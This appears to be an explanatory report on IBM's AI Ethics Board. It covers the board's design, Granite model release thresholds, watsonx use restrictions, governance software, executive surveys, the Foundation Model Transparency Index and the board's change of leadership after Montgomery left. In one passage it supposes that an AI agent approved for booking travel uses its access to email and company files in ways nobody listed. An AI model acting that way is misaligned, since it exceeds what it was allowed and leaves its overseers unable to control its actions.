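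Montgomery answered that trust gives a company a competitive advantage, so responsible conduct is also profitable, though she did not think this was always true. At the Canadian conference she said that academics can study trust more deeply than a corporation, whose commercial interests "may not fully align" with spending so much on trust and safety. IBM's withdrawal from general purpose facial recognition is some evidence that a company will give up a product line on ethical grounds. It doesn't show that IBM would give up a product it depended on, or that its competitors would follow. Foster's objection is an argument for the law that Montgomery was also requesting, and it leaves her with little reason to think that voluntary boards would spread far without one.

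Her appeal to customers has a more basic weakness, because the customer is often not the person harmed. When a bank buys a lending model, loan applicants live with its decisions. They have no contract with IBM to cancel, and may not know that IBM supplied the model. An employer can be satisfied with hiring software that unfairly rejects people who never get to complain. People whose faces are in a police database have even less say in who supplies the software.

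Montgomery recognised the problem. She told the Canadian audience that policymakers needed to hear from "those who are subject to the technology" and not only from private industry. In her Chamber of Commerce interview she called for mandatory ways for consumers to give feedback. The impact assessments she wanted for risky uses would also help, by obliging a company to look for harm to people outside the sale. Discrimination law gives the bank its own reason to demand a fair model. These are good answers for harms that the law already recognises and that someone can detect. But they depend on regulation rather than customers' buying decisions, and IBM did not apply her advice about affected people to the membership of its own board.

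### IBM's board as a design

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier built *How to design an AI ethics board* around five questions. They wrote mainly for companies developing the most advanced AI, and IBM is not among their examples, but the questions apply to its board quite well:

| Question | What the three researchers advise or observe | IBM's board |
|---|---|---|
| What is it responsible for? | It could advise directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, interpret principles or protect whistleblowers | It reviews use cases, applies IBM's principles and sponsors training, research and policy advocacy |
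| What is its legal structure? | External boards are more independent; internal boards get information more easily | Internal, under the Policy Advisory Committee |
| Who sits on it? | Most boards have 10 to 20 members, who should be diverse and represent marginalised communities | About 20 department leaders, all from IBM |
| How does it decide, and do its decisions bind? | Binding decisions are probably more effective, but an internal board can hardly make them legally binding | It can refuse projects, but IBM has not published its voting rules |
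| What resources does it have? | Indirect funding protects independence, and a board should check what management tells it | IBM staff support it, including a project office under the chief privacy officer |

IBM's board does best on access and seniority. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say that senior members find it easier to get information and influence important decisions. But IBM's members also run the departments that build and sell the products. The researchers warn that people on an internal board find it harder to play an adversarial role, particularly when safety conflicts with profit, and have less protection if they recommend something unpopular.

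A board without legal power can still put pressure on a company by publishing its decisions, or its members can resign in protest. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned over a Taser-equipped drone for schools. They were outsiders, so resigning did not put their main jobs at risk. An IBM executive who resigned publicly would be in open conflict with their employer.

The researchers see an ethics board as an additional "layer of defense", not a substitute for other controls, which supports Montgomery's call for both a board and legislation. They also point out that senior management can disband an internal board at any time. IBM's board therefore needed the continuing support of the company's leaders, whoever its co-chairs were.

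## A company-wide program, and the board after Montgomery, 2023 to 2026

The board's reviews relied on someone at IBM knowing what a system was for. Generative AI made that harder because customers can adapt the foundation models behind it, which are trained on broad collections of data, to many purposes. IBM began training its own family of these models, called Granite, in 2023. A bank might use a Granite model to summarise contracts and an insurer might use the same model to answer claimants, and IBM may not know about either use when it finishes the model.

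The board published a white paper on foundation models that covered the risks they share with older AI, the risks they make worse and the ones they introduce. In a 2025 disclosure to university researchers, IBM wrote that the board also examines Granite models, including proposed features, and provides "feedback and development considerations" before release, which sounds more like advice than a power to reject a model or feature.

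IBM has a firmer rule for releases. It holds back any Granite model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts covering seven kinds of harm. Higher scores mean safer responses. One Granite 3.0 model scored from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. Because the threshold applies to the average, a model could pass while doing badly on one kind of harm. IBM did not say whether the board chose the threshold.

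IBM has much less control over Granite after release. Anyone can download it under a licence that puts no limits on its use, but clients who reach it through watsonx, IBM's AI platform, must agree not to use it for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or fully automated decisions in critical processes or where someone's legal rights are at stake. The ban on automated decisions makes IBM's first principle, that AI should augment people, more precise than it was in 2018. IBM relies on clients to report their own high-risk activity, and suspends those it finds breaking the rules. It also promises not to log what clients type into the models or what comes back, which is good for privacy but makes unreported breaches hard to detect.

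### The Integrated Governance Program

IBM built the Integrated Governance Program, a compliance system covering privacy, data and AI, because a committee of 20 or so executives can't check every AI system at the company against every new law. The program extended IBM's existing privacy program. A privacy program already has to track which systems hold personal data, who is responsible for them and what the law requires, so IBM could add questions about AI to processes its staff already followed. Each business unit had Privacy and AI Leads.

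The program includes the AI Baseline, to which the board contributes. IBM describes it as identifying the principles common to AI regulations and voluntary commitments. IBM has signed two commitments on disinformation and five general ones on AI, including Canada's code of conduct, the G7's Hiroshima code and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. If several of these and a new law all called for records of a model's training data, a product team that meets the Baseline could keep one set of records for all of them. The Baseline would leave out anything that only one law requires, so IBM still has to look for local rules such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

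IBM says the program moved it from a "more reactive" approach to continuous compliance. In practice, this should mean keeping records current and monitoring systems in use, instead of starting a new project for each new law. Monitoring can catch changes in a system's data, users and behaviour that happen after a pre-launch review. IBM supports the program with yearly AI ethics education for every employee and training for suppliers. It had trained more than 600 suppliers by the end of 2023, against a target of 1,000 by 2025.

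The program can't replace the board, because compliance mostly concerns what the law or a signed commitment requires. In its best-known refusals, the board rejected things that IBM could probably have sold legally.

An outside auditor, Schellman, has checked at least some of this work. It had access to Granite's training data during an audit for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification gives customers some assurance that IBM has suitable processes and follows them. It does not cover whether IBM should have taken on a particular project.

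### The AI Risk Atlas and AI agents

In 2024, IBM turned the board's white paper into the AI Risk Atlas, a freely available catalogue. The atlas covered more than 60 risks that November. It describes each risk's possible impact and gives practical examples.

In a questionnaire called the Risk Identification Assessment, a team answers questions about what it wants to build, and the answers determine which risks in the catalogue apply. The team uses the resulting risk profile to choose mitigations and guardrails. For example, a bank might want an assistant that drafts letters to loan applicants. The profile might include leaks of personal data if the assistant will read customers' records, and invented facts if its letters will go to the public. The bank could then keep account numbers out of the drafts and have an employee check each letter.

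This is more systematic than asking a focal point to think of everything that could go wrong. But a team filling in the questionnaire has usually already decided that it wants an AI system, and a catalogue of AI risks is unlikely to lead it to a simpler method, such as the manual checks in the fever case.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are harder to profile in advance. An agent approved for booking travel may also have access to email and company files, and may use them in ways that nobody listed. IBM's technical answer has been to check agents while they work. Its Granite Guardian model looks for invalid or invented calls from agents to other programs. In October 2026 IBM (2026) announced tools that find the agents in a client's systems, give them verified identities, limit what they can access and trace what they did. The tools also help clients establish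 who owns each agent, which they need to know before they can hold anyone responsible for it.

The board's part in this is less clear. IBM describes the board's remit as AI and emerging technologies such as quantum computing, which includes agents. But the October tools are products for clients, so they do not show how the board reviews the agents that IBM itself wants to build or use.

### Selling the method

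IBM sells much of this approach as watsonx.governance, software that tracks a company's AI systems, their risks and the rules that apply to them. It includes the Risk Atlas and the questionnaire. In June 2026 the research firm Gartner named IBM a leader in its first ranking of such products. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), who both work on the product at IBM, announced this in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*.

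The sales create a conflict of interest. IBM earns money when other companies worry about AI governance, and its board produces material that goes into the product. The company also has a reason to emphasise the kinds of risk that software can track, and to present its own board as a success. Chief executive Arvind Krishna makes trust part of the pitch to customers, asking "Who do you want to trust?" in an interview with Millward (2026). *IBM CEO Krishna* put IBM's AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue early that year. Governance software would be only part of that, but if IBM admitted that its board had approved something harmful, it would weaken the claim to be trustworthy that helps sell the rest.

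IBM replies that it uses the tools itself. It calls the Integrated Governance Program a "living lab" for its products, since the program runs on watsonx and other IBM technology. This is fair evidence about the software, because a large company that depends on a tool every day will find faults that a demonstration would miss. But it doesn't show that the board makes good decisions, and IBM chooses which results to publish.

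The conflict may even help the board survive, because IBM's leaders have less reason to disband it while it supports a product line. But this does less to protect the board's freedom to turn down business.

### IBM's surveys of other companies

The same conflict applies to IBM's 2026 surveys. In October, IBM (2026) published a survey by the polling firm Censuswide of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eighty per cent said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed a governance policy or framework in response.

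IBM presents this as a failure to keep up, which is possible but doesn't follow from the numbers. An "incident" could be an agent failure, a data exposure, a wrong decision or a security breach, and nobody outside the companies checked how serious the incidents were. A company that didn't change its policy after an incident may have ignored a warning, or it may have found that the policy worked and someone had broken it.

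The less prominent answers are more useful for judging Montgomery's advice. She wanted every company to make someone accountable for AI, and 98% of the executives said theirs had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for harm caused by an agent, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. So a company can formally assign responsibility for AI risk and still be unsure who answers for a particular failure. When deployment ran ahead of governance, 56% carried on within agreed limits and 33% waited.

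The survey also weakens her argument that customers will punish irresponsible suppliers. Of the executives surveyed, 54% admitted gaps in how they governed AI from vendors and partners, and only 13% required independent assurance or certification for it. If that is typical, most of IBM's potential customers cannot tell a careful supplier from one that only sounds careful. IBM has an interest in reporting such gaps, but this finding does not help its own sales argument.

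Two other IBM studies make stronger claims with less support. In June, IBM (2026) reported that two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In sponsored content about the study on GovTech, IBM wrote that companies that build controls into their AI had 16 times more agents than companies relying on manual governance, and 18% higher operating margins. IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in Motion* (2026), based on 1,006 executives, found that companies that favoured its recommended style of governance were 13 times more likely to be scaling up AI. None of this shows that governance caused the gains. Profitable, well-run companies can afford both more agents and better controls, and the style of governance linked to better results resembles what IBM sells.

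### The transparency index

Better outside evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, compiled the information for the six that did not, and then discussed the scores with the companies.

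IBM scored 95 in the index's December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest. The average was just under 41, and no company had scored higher than 95 in any of the three editions. IBM named the companies that license data to it and estimated that one Granite model had cost about $10 million to build. It also satisfied six indicators that no other company did. IBM had scored 64 in 2024, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists it as one of two companies whose scores rose significantly while most fell. The researchers changed the indicators between the editions and made several of them harder, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the harder indicators make IBM's rise more impressive.

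IBM lost its five points on these indicators:

| What the researchers asked for | IBM's answer |
|---|---|
| How far the training data overlaps with the tests of the model's abilities | It had not measured this for Granite 3 and planned to for Granite 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of safety measures | It had no such tests, because it did not measure risks before applying the measures |
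| Use of the model by country | It named the regions where it offers Granite and said most use on watsonx was in the US |
| The five businesses that use the model most | It had no usage data; the researchers replied that it could have ranked clients by revenue |
| How often it enforces its rules on acceptable use | It does not publish this |

The last two matter most for judging IBM's governance. The public watsonx terms ban mass surveillance, but outsiders can't tell who the main clients are or whether IBM has ever suspended one.

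IBM's effort explains part of its high score. Wan and colleagues found that companies did considerably better when they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, and IBM wrote its own. Its type of business also helps, since the top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, told IBM Research that the pitch to customers had always been, "Here is how the sausage is made." This partly supports Montgomery's view that openness can be good for business, at least for a company with customers like IBM's.

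The index measures what a company discloses about its models, not how well it behaves. IBM gained a point for stating that it does not work with governments on testing Granite after release, and another for stating that it cannot detect text the models generate. It earned the point for oversight by describing the AI Ethics Board and its reviews of Granite, but a company that admitted to having no such body would have earned it too. The score of 95 therefore shows that IBM is unusually open about Granite. It is not evidence that the board stops harmful projects, and it doesn't cover contracts such as the one with the Home Office.

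### The succession

The researchers gathered that information around the time Montgomery left. Her last title at IBM was vice president and chief privacy and responsible technology officer, according to her biography from the National Association of Corporate Directors, although IBM's page about her uses the earlier "privacy and trust". In May 2025, after about 30 years at IBM, she joined General Motors as chief privacy and trust officer and assistant general counsel. The job includes data and AI governance, so she again oversees both privacy and AI. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that an IBM spokesman confirmed her departure but would not discuss whether the company planned to replace her.

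Her successor as co-chair is Betsy Greytok, another IBM lawyer. Greytok's online CV lists her as associate general counsel for responsible technology since April 2025, a title that doesn't include privacy. Montgomery's office had provided the board's staff and its connection to the company's compliance work, and it is unclear whether Greytok has the same authority over either.

Rossi remains co-chair. Her title used to refer to AI ethics, but the 2026 SNF Nostos conference, where she took part, listed her as IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance. The board has also dropped "ethics" from its name and is now the IBM Responsible Technology Board. IBM still used the old name in its November 2024 review and in its 2025 disclosure for the transparency index, so the change probably came in 2025 or later.

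The new name fits a remit beyond AI, but the board had already been looking beyond AI for years. For example, it discussed brain implants in 2021. IBM describes the board's formal role as much the same as before.

Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which they say "aren't there to stop us" but let us drive faster. Montgomery similarly argued that trust speeds up the adoption of technology. She also told interviewers about products the board had stopped, and IBM has not publicised a comparable refusal since she left.
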